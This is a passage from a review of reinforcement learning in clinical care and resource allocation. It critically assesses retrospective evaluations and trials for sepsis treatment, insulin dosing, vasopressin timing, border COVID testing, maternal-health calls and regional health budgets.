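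Clinicians do not make decisions at fixed intervals. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found in a simulated trial that policies trained on records resampled into regular time steps adapt poorly when the time between decisions varies. Tests on records with the same regular steps could not reveal this weakness, and the paper warns that misleadingly good results could lead to a premature clinical trial.

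### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

Even a correctly timed record can be a bad example. Clinicians may stop vasopressors while lactate is rising because a dying patient has moved to comfort care. If the record omits that decision, an algorithm may learn to reduce vasopressors whenever lactate rises, including for patients who could recover. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) call this toxic mimicry.

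Their audit, due for presentation in November 2026, changes a patient's measurements and checks whether the recommended treatment responds as sepsis guidelines suggest. Of two models trained on MIMIC-III, one lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, while the other responded consistently with the guidelines. The second model combined CQL with importance weighting and a shield on its actions, so it is unclear from the comparison which of these helped. Luo and colleagues tested their cooling models similarly, by changing one setting at a time.

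Such a test can catch a dangerous pattern that an average score hides, but its results depend on the guideline it uses. Lactate can rise for several reasons, and not all of them call for more vasopressor. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the outcomes of a policy that may differ from recorded care, so Ren and Liao go too far when they also argue that it measures only imitation. An unrecorded switch to comfort care can still distort the estimate.

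### What conservatism leaves unrepaired

Conservatism limits how far a policy departs from recorded care. This helps when the danger comes from an action with only six recorded cases, but the faults found in these audits also affect common treatments with thousands of cases. If comfort care is common among dying patients, stopping a vasopressor is well supported in their recorded states, so a penalty on rare actions will not discourage it.

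A penalty also does not change what the reward measures. In the stroke registry, CQL still produced the apparent gain of 0.0101, and the estimate fell only when Rhee changed the reward. A penalty cannot correct for a hidden cause either, as the earlier example with two doses showed.

A policy that stays close to mistimed records can still depart from current practice. In the earlier example, the clinician gave a high dose at a pressure of 55, but the data pair that dose with a pressure of 70. A policy that copied the data perfectly would give a high dose to patients at 70, unlike the clinician. A stronger penalty for departing from the data would make the policy reproduce this error more closely.

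### Choosing candidates for trials

Defenders of retrospective studies can accept these criticisms and still value the studies as a way to decide which policies deserve a trial. Researchers can often correct the faults that audits have found. *Off by a Beat* presents its correction as a way to build more reliable models for the bedside, and Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that includes fitted Q-evaluation, a corrected reward and a comparison with simpler statistical methods. Rhee would treat a positive result as a hypothesis until the reward has passed such tests. The checklist was developed from the same Korean data, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere.

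An imperfect screen can still save a good deal of effort. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate policies would help patients, and a retrospective screen passes 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90. A policy that passes then has a 23% chance of helping, compared with 10% for one picked at random. But if all the candidates share a fault that also raises their scores, the screen might pass the same 8 helpful policies and 72 of the other 90, which would bring the chance back down to 10%. This defence of screening therefore depends on finding shared faults before the selection, which is why mistimed test data matter so much.

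Records can also help researchers choose which patients to enrol. In the stroke registry, estimated treatment effects were 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones, and Rhee suggests that future trials examine these groups separately. But before the reward was corrected, the policy also seemed to offer more to hospitals whose physicians agreed with it less often (correlation −0.495 across the 20 hospitals). After the correction, the correlation was −0.026, so a trial that had chosen its hospitals on this basis would have relied on an artefact.

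## Trials with patients and field studies of allocation

In a prospective study, researchers run a policy on real cases as they arise and record what happens. The strength of the evidence depends greatly on the study's design. In shadow mode, the system produces advice that the treating clinicians never see. In a single-arm trial, every patient receives the advised treatment, so there is no comparison group to show how they would have fared without it. A randomised trial provides one. Few medical policies from reinforcement learning have reached a randomised trial, and those few mostly make decisions that are easy to reverse.

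### Insulin on the ward

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, took a policy from patient records to the bedside. Their system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They fitted a model of patients' blood sugar to the records of 12,981 patients, and the policy practised in that model. In simplified form, training minimised

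(loss on recorded treatment) + ε₁ · (loss on simulated treatment) + ε₂ · (difference from the clinicians' doses)

The first two terms reward doses that lead to good blood sugar, and the last keeps the policy close to the clinicians' usual dosing, as several conservative methods do. Both weights were 1. The reward was −1, its lowest value, for any reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre, so a reading of 69 received the same reward as a dangerous 40.

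Sixteen patients then received doses from RL-DITR for up to five days. The physician in charge reviewed the doses twice a day, could reject any of them, and adopted 90.2%. Mean blood sugar fell from 11.1 millimoles per litre (about 200 milligrams per decilitre) in the first 24 hours to 8.6 (about 155) in the last 24. The share of time with blood sugar between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 70 barely changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

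These patients were in hospital because their blood sugar was poorly controlled, and they ate standard meals there, so they would probably have improved under any competent care. To decide how many patients they needed, Wang and colleagues themselves assumed that blood sugar would start at about 11 and fall by 2.5 when clinicians adjusted the insulin. Under RL-DITR it also fell by 2.5. The trial therefore shows that physicians were willing to use the doses and that these worked about as well as ordinary care was expected to. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

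Several of the same researchers also ran a larger randomised trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to doses chosen either by a system called iNCDSS or by senior endocrinologists. The result should not count as a randomised test of reinforcement learning without evidence that iNCDSS and RL-DITR share an algorithm. The article describes iNCDSS as using machine learning but never mentions reinforcement learning, and it cites a different pilot study rather than RL-DITR. Enrolment also began in October 2021, eight months before the RL-DITR trial.

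It is still the best available guide to what such a test would involve. A sensor measured blood sugar continuously for five days. The patients had no access to its readings, and the physicians did not use them to choose doses:

| Measure | iNCDSS | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dl | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time above 250 mg/dl | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dl | 3.3% | 3.1% |
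| Mean glucose (mg/dl) | 139.9 | 144.4 |

The trial aimed to show that time in range under the system was no more than 6 percentage points (about 86 minutes a day) lower than under the physicians. The adjusted difference was 2.7 points in the system's favour (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0), which meets that aim but does not show that the system was better. Time below 54 mg/dL did not differ reliably either, and nobody in either group had a glucose reading below 40 mg/dL.

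Physicians reviewed each recommendation on their morning round and adopted 752 of 760, so the results mostly reflect the system's own doses. If any of the eight rejected doses would have caused a severe episode, the physicians prevented it, and the system appears safer in the trial than it was. The trial also excluded patients with severe infections, severe kidney disease or planned surgery, whose need for insulin can change quickly. A policy such as GLUCOSE, which sets doses for patients just after heart surgery, would need its own trial.

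### The AI Clinician after 2018

The AI Clinician, whose benefits in sepsis were estimated from American records, has moved more slowly towards trials with patients. The first planned step was a shadow-mode study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, which would run the system in two NHS trusts without showing its advice to the clinicians on duty. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. According to a later registry entry, the researchers presented batches of de-identified patient data to off-duty intensive-care clinicians.

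Shadow mode is a good test for population shift. The AI Clinician learned from patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and a British hospital today has different patients, equipment and habits. Shadow mode can also reveal action shift, because researchers can compare each suggested dose with the dose the patient received. It cannot reveal state shift, because the next measurement always follows from the clinician's treatment rather than the system's advice. If the system suggests too much fluid on Monday, for example, its data on Tuesday still come from a patient who received the right amount.

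Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* was planned as an observational study of whether the system could run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, in preparation for a large randomised trial. It was to have 64 participants, a figure that appears to include the doctors who would judge the system as well as the patients. One copy of the registry entry still lists the study as "Not yet enrolling". Another gives its status as unknown, with a planned finish in June 2023 and no update since February 2023. No results on patients' outcomes appear to have come from either study.

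Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and checked how often the AI Clinician's advice would create them in recorded cases. The advice was hazardous less often than the clinicians' decisions for three of the four, with no clear difference for the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage hazardous advice and retrained the system. Checking for defined hazards is useful for catching foreseeable mistakes, but it misses any hazard that nobody has defined.

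*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) gave doctors written cases with doses suggested by the AI Clinician. The suggestions changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding a simple explanation had no further effect. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) put doctors in a simulated intensive-care room. The AI was hypothetical, according to the study's registry entry, *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, and the researchers deliberately included unsafe suggestions among the safe ones. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones.

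If 20 of every 1,000 suggestions in real use were unsafe, then at those rates three or four of them would get through, and doctors would also stop 284 safe ones. Real errors might be harder to spot, because the researchers designed the unsafe suggestions so that most clinicians would consider them inappropriate. A more fundamental problem with relying on doctors to override the system is that a learned policy can only improve on current care where it disagrees with them, and those are the cases in which they are most likely to reject its advice. If they accept only what they would have done anyway, the system is safe but doesn't improve care.

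Results from other decision aids in intensive care suggest that expectations should be modest. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials covering about 100,000 patients. In eight, the decision aid improved some aspect of care, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse, but only two trials reported fewer deaths. Both tested warning systems, which alert staff to patients who may need attention but leave treatment decisions to the staff.

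### From a vasopressin recommendation to a trial

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays too low. They disagree about when to add it, and guidelines suggest doing so at a norepinephrine dose between 0.25 and 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026) reports that the learned policy in the OVISS study started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20, compared with 0.37 in practice.

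Earlier trials are consistent with such a benefit but do not establish it. In the VASST trial, vasopressin did not reduce deaths overall, but patients with less severe shock may have benefited. In the VANISH trial, patients started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, and their mortality did not differ from that of patients given norepinephrine alone. Hiroto and colleagues consider starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of around 0.2 promising but still investigational.

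The OVISS reward is another reason for caution. *ABC’S of AI* reports that the policy lost 20 points for a death and gained one for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose, and warns that many small gains could outweigh the penalty for death. Vasopressin raises blood pressure by a separate route, so patients who receive it generally need less norepinephrine. The reward could therefore favour starting vasopressin early even if doing so saved no lives. The paper also objects that OVISS compared its policy with simple rules that start vasopressin unusually late, for example at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7. A rule that starts it at 0.25 might do as well as the learned policy.

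A relevant trial, VASSPR, was already under way when OVISS appeared. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which compares two thresholds for starting vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Under one strategy, staff start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1, and under the other they wait until 0.4. Each hospital began with a randomly assigned strategy and then switched every month. Patients remain in their original group even if the hospital switches during their stay.

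This design resembles the daily alternation at the commercial cooling sites, but each new patient arrives unaffected by last month's strategy, so researchers can attribute deaths to one strategy or the other. The hospitals built the thresholds into their electronic orders, and nurses start the drug when the dose reaches the assigned level. Doctors can still depart from the strategy, but the main analysis counts every patient in the assigned group, because removing patients whose doctors disagreed would bring back the confounding that randomisation removes.

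VASSPR can show whether starting early leads to fewer deaths within 28 days than starting late. It cannot test the OVISS policy, which uses 14 measurements to choose when to start for each patient. If patients do better with the lower threshold, that would strongly support starting earlier in general, but it would also strongly support the idea that one fixed threshold is enough. If patients do worse at 0.1, starting at 0.20 could still be right. If there is no difference on average, the learned policy might still help by identifying the patients who benefit. Only a trial that assigns some patients to the learned policy and others to a simple threshold, such as 0.20, would show whether learning adds any benefit.

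The trial's size would also make a result of no difference hard to interpret. Peltan and colleagues planned for 2,050 patients and 33% mortality at the higher threshold, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27.6%. The odds ratio of 0.81 projected by OVISS would lower mortality only to 28.5%. On the same assumptions, VASSPR would have about a 64% chance of detecting that fall, so it could miss a benefit as large as the one OVISS projected. About 30% of the expected patients never need a dose of 0.1 and receive the same care under both strategies, which dilutes any effect. The final sample may be larger than planned, since most hospitals enrolled for longer than the plan assumed.

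In January 2025 an independent board reviewed the interim data and recommended that the trial continue unchanged. Enrolment was due to end in July 2025. The protocol appeared in November 2025 without results, and none seem to have been published as of early October 2026.

### Learning on people within limits

Researchers train policies for insulin dosing and sepsis treatment on patient records and do not update them afterward. In a few other settings, they have let an algorithm learn by trying actions on people, after restricting which actions it could choose.

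In spinal-cord stimulation, surgeons place an array of electrodes near the spinal cord of a person with paralysis, and therapists look for a pattern of current that helps the muscles work. They can't try every pattern because there are too many, and some are painful. Sui and colleagues used this problem in 2015 to test SafeOpt, the method that certifies new settings as safe based on their distance from settings known to be safe. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), they reported clinical experiments with a successor, StageOpt.

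Like CoLSafe-MDP, StageOpt first enlarges the certified region and then looks for the most effective setting inside it. When the benefit cannot be quantified, it can also use preferences, such as a judgement that one setting was better than the last. Sui and colleagues report that the method optimised the therapy safely and effectively. Their experiments examined the search for a good setting, but did not compare patients' long-term recovery with recovery under settings chosen by a therapist.

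Electrical stimulation suits safe exploration unusually well. A therapist can try a setting, see how the muscles respond and switch the current off. The next trial then starts from nearly the same state, so the method does not have to plan a safe return to an earlier state. Vasopressors have few of these advantages. Even with stimulation, the safety guarantee depends on small changes in the current causing only small changes in comfort.

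HeartSteps, a phone programme that suggests walks, limits the probability of each action rather than the set of available actions. It can prompt a person at five times of day. An early version sent prompts with a fixed probability, so each participant was randomised about 200 times over six weeks. Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 that a suggestion raised the step count over the next half hour by 14% on average (p = 0.06). The increase was 66% at the start and then faded, probably because people got used to the messages.

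Later versions use reinforcement learning to adjust the probability of sending a prompt based on the person and the moment, but keep it between a lower and an upper bound. With bounds of 0.1 and 0.8, for instance, the algorithm sends no prompt at least one time in five, even when it estimates that a prompt would be very effective, which limits annoyance. It also sends a prompt at least one time in ten, even when it estimates that prompts have no effect, so that the resulting data can correct the estimate if it is wrong.

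The bounds also make the data more useful for later analysis. In importance sampling, the weight for each decision is at most 1/0.1 = 10 if a prompt was sent and 1/0.2 = 5 if it was not. Every action has some chance of being chosen at every decision, and the researchers know the exact probabilities, whereas a hospital has to estimate them for its own treatment decisions. The weights still multiply over many decisions, so this works best for questions about the next half hour. The drawback is that the programme must keep sending some prompts that are predicted to fail. That is acceptable for a message about a walk, but no ethics committee would approve a 10% minimum probability of giving a dose that doctors think is harmful.

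Researchers can also limit an algorithm to options that are all acceptable care. Piette and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, ran a randomised trial with 278 American veterans who had chronic back pain. For one group, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose each week between a long call with a therapist, a short call and an automated message. After three months, these patients did no worse than patients who had a long call every week, and the programme used less than half the therapist time. The worst mistake the algorithm could make was to give a patient too little support for a week.

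### Border tests in Greece

The same question of limits arises when a policy allocates a scarce resource. In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders but could test only a small share of arriving travellers for COVID-19. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani et al., 2021) describes Eva, the system that selected travellers for testing at all Greek borders.

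Travellers filled in a form before arrival with their country and region of origin, age and sex. Eva grouped them into types and estimated the share infected in each type from the results of recent arrivals. It divided the tests between types that seemed to have many infections and types whose estimates were uncertain, without assigning any entry point more tests than its staff could carry out. Results took up to two days, so Eva also counted tests still at the laboratory to avoid assigning too many to the same uncertain type.

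Eva thus raised the scores of rarely tested groups, whereas a pessimistic method lowers them. Suppose that 40 of 4,000 travellers from one region tested positive and none of ten from another did. A pessimistic rule would keep testing the first group. Eva would also test some travellers from the second, since ten negative results are compatible with an infection rate of up to 26%. The cautious choice depends on which mistake is worse. Exploration is appropriate here because a wasted test does little harm, while ignoring an unfamiliar group could let an outbreak in.

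Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on published figures for each country, such as cases per head. No group of entry points used random testing for comparison, so they calculated these ratios by reweighting Eva's own results.

An invented example shows why that can work. Suppose 1,000 travellers of type A arrive, of whom 2% are infected, and 4,000 of type B, of whom 0.25% are. There are 500 tests:

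| | Tests for A | Tests for B | Expected infections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted testing | 400 | 100 | 8.25 |
| Random testing | 100 | 400 | 3.00 |

An analyst who sees only the targeted results can estimate how many positives random testing would have found by giving each type A positive a weight of 100/400 and each type B positive a weight of 400/100. The total is 8 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 4 = 3, which is correct. The method requires some tests of every type and a random choice of travellers within each type, so it would fail if border staff picked out people who looked ill. The estimate is also noisy, because each type B positive counts four times.

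The comparison with published figures needs more modelling, and its result depends on the period. Countries counted cases differently and reported them late, and Bastani and colleagues found that these figures were poor predictors of infections among travellers in the summer of 2020. Finding an infected traveller is a direct benefit, but the study does not measure how many infections in Greece this prevented.

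### Health workers' calls in India

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many gradually stop listening. A call from a health worker can get them to listen again, but health workers can call only a small fraction of the mothers. The SAHELI system, which ARMMAN has used since 2022, chooses whom to call each week.

It treats each mother as a small decision problem with two states, engaged or not, depending on whether she listened to a message for at least 30 seconds that week. For each mother it calculates a Whittle index, the value of λ at which

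Q(s, no call) + λ = Q(s, call)

A mother's index is the extra reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. Mothers with the highest indices receive the calls. A mother's index is low if a call would raise her probability of staying engaged from 90% to 92%, and much higher if it would raise it from 30% to 50%. The index is also low for a mother whose probability would rise only from 5% to 7%, although she would come first in a ranking by risk of dropping out.

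The probabilities are estimated from past data, so coverage is again a problem. Most mothers on record never received a call, so the data contain plenty of evidence about engagement without calls but little about the effect of calling. The developers therefore grouped mothers who behaved alike without calls and pooled the data from the few calls in each group. They matched new mothers to a group by characteristics such as age and education. Pooling gives steadier estimates but can hide differences within a group.

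Mate and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. They randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three equal groups and followed them for seven weeks. In one group the algorithm chose whom to call, in another health workers made the same number of calls in a fixed order, and the third received no such calls. The budget allowed at most about 225 calls a week, or 3% of a group.

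The algorithm's choices of whom to call prevented 622 drops in engagement compared with no calls, a 32% reduction (p = 0.044). Calls in a fixed order prevented 101, a 5% reduction that could easily be due to chance. Compared directly with fixed-order calls, the algorithm reduced drops by 28%, but this result is less certain than the 32% reduction (p = 0.098). This is still the strongest design among the allocation studies here, because random assignment balances the groups and the fixed-order group separates the effect of choosing well from the effect of calling at all.

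The outcome measured was listening to messages, not the health of mothers and babies. The index also doesn't guarantee anyone a call. A mother whom the algorithm rates as hard to persuade may never get one, and if poorer women tend to be harder to persuade, they will repeatedly miss out under the efficient policy. Guaranteeing every mother a minimum level of service would prevent that, but would somewhat reduce total engagement.

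### Health budgets in Thailand

*Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to the health budget of a region with 4.6 million people. Every quarter, the system divides money among nutrition, mental health, risky behaviour such as heavy drinking, and accident prevention. The researchers trained it in a simulator with 460,000 artificial inhabitants, which they fitted to health surveys, budget records and accident reports.

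The system checks a plan's total cost and how evenly its health improvements are spread across five income groups. It measures evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups gain equally and rises with inequality. In an example from the paper, the first plan cost 128 million baht against a budget of 125 million and had a coefficient of 0.31 against a limit of 0.25. The system adjusted the plan, reducing the cost to 119 million baht and the coefficient to 0.23. It also limits how fast the budget can change from quarter to quarter, and rejects policies that do worse than the existing one under pessimistic assumptions. Experts rejected or changed 8.2% of the candidates during training.

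The equity limit applies to gains, so it does not require existing gaps to close. If the poorest group starts with the worst health and every group gains the same amount, the coefficient is 0 and the gap stays as wide as before. The limit also sets no minimum gain, so equally tiny gains for all five groups would satisfy it.

The study's best-known results are simulated. Compared with past budgets, the chosen policy averted 34.1% more disability-adjusted life years, a measure that combines early death and years lived in poor health. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.243 to 0.187. Both policies ran in the simulator the system had trained in, so the gain may partly reflect simulator errors that the system learned to exploit. Songserm and colleagues checked the simulator against three earlier local campaigns, and its predictions were off by 12.4% on average, compared with 15.2% for experts. This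 supports using the simulator for similar campaigns, but is weaker support for using it on budgets unlike any in the region's history.

In a 2023 field pilot, Yasothon, a province of 547,000 people, used the system's quarterly plans after local officials had adapted them, while neighbouring Roi Et carried on as before. A combined health score improved by 23.1 points more in Yasothon than in Roi Et (95% interval 18.7 to 27.5).

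That interval is far too narrow to measure uncertainty about the policy. It can reflect variation between people or districts, but not between provinces, because there was only one province on each side of the comparison. If Yasothon also had a new hospital director or a better harvest that year, surveying more residents would not separate that from the effect of the budget. Songserm and colleagues say the two provinces share regional governance, yet Roi Et is not among the five provinces they list for the region. Yasothon had also recently tightened enforcement of alcohol laws in one of the campaigns used to check the simulator, and some of that campaign's benefit may have arrived during the pilot.

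The score also includes how many people were screened for depression and how many used mental health services. Money for screening raises these numbers directly, whether or not anyone's health improves. The pilot shows that officials could work with the system for a year. Its result would justify a trial that randomly assigns many districts, but does not confirm the simulated 34.1%.

### When past data can rank allocation rules

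Few agencies can run a trial for every rule they consider, so they would like to compare candidates on past data first. Suppose a charity has n clients and can call k of them each week. Rules A and B both produce a list of k names. If τᵢ is the effect of a call on client i, the difference between the rules is

V(A) − V(B) = (1/n) · (sum of τᵢ for clients only on list A − sum of τᵢ for clients only on list B)

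The comparison between the rules depends only on clients who appear on one list but not the other, since all other clients would be treated the same under both rules. Past data can settle the comparison only if some of these clients received a call and others did not, for reasons unrelated to how they would have fared.

Suppose the charity has 10,000 clients and used to call 300 of them at random each week. Two sensible new rules would each pick 300 clients a week, with 200 in common and 100 that differ. On average, three of each rule's 100 distinct picks would have received a random call in a given week, which gives about 150 calls per rule after 50 weeks. If about half of the clients stay engaged and the weeks are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference in average effect is about 11.5 percentage points, so even a year of perfectly random calls might not be enough to determine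 which rule is better.

The charity could do better by drawing its 300 calls at random from a shortlist of the 1,000 most promising clients. If both rules choose from that shortlist, about 30 of each 100 disputed clients receive a call every week, and the margin falls to about 4.3 points. The lottery sacrifices little benefit if nobody knows which shortlisted clients would gain most from a call, and it has the same purpose as the lower bound in HeartSteps.

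Data collected under a strict allocation rule are the worst for evaluating a different one. If a charity always called the 300 clients with the highest risk scores, its records contain no calls to anyone else, however many years they cover. Evaluating a rule that prioritizes clients with moderate risk would then require a model that extrapolates. Data from health workers who chose freely whom to call have better coverage, but hidden confounding may bias the results.

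As with treatment policies, errors can change the ranking of candidate rules because they rarely affect all of them equally. A model that predicts who will drop out, rather than who will respond to a call, systematically favours rules that choose people who would drop out even if called. Its scores can still look excellent because drop-out is easy to predict.

A randomised trial can yield more information than the simple difference between its groups. Because only a few per cent of clients receive a call, most of that difference is chance variation among people whom no call could have affected. Mate and colleagues showed in 2023 that researchers can reduce this noise after the trial by exchanging clients between groups in the analysis, provided the exchange would not have changed who received a call. The estimate becomes more precise and remains unbiased, but only because the original assignment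 was random.
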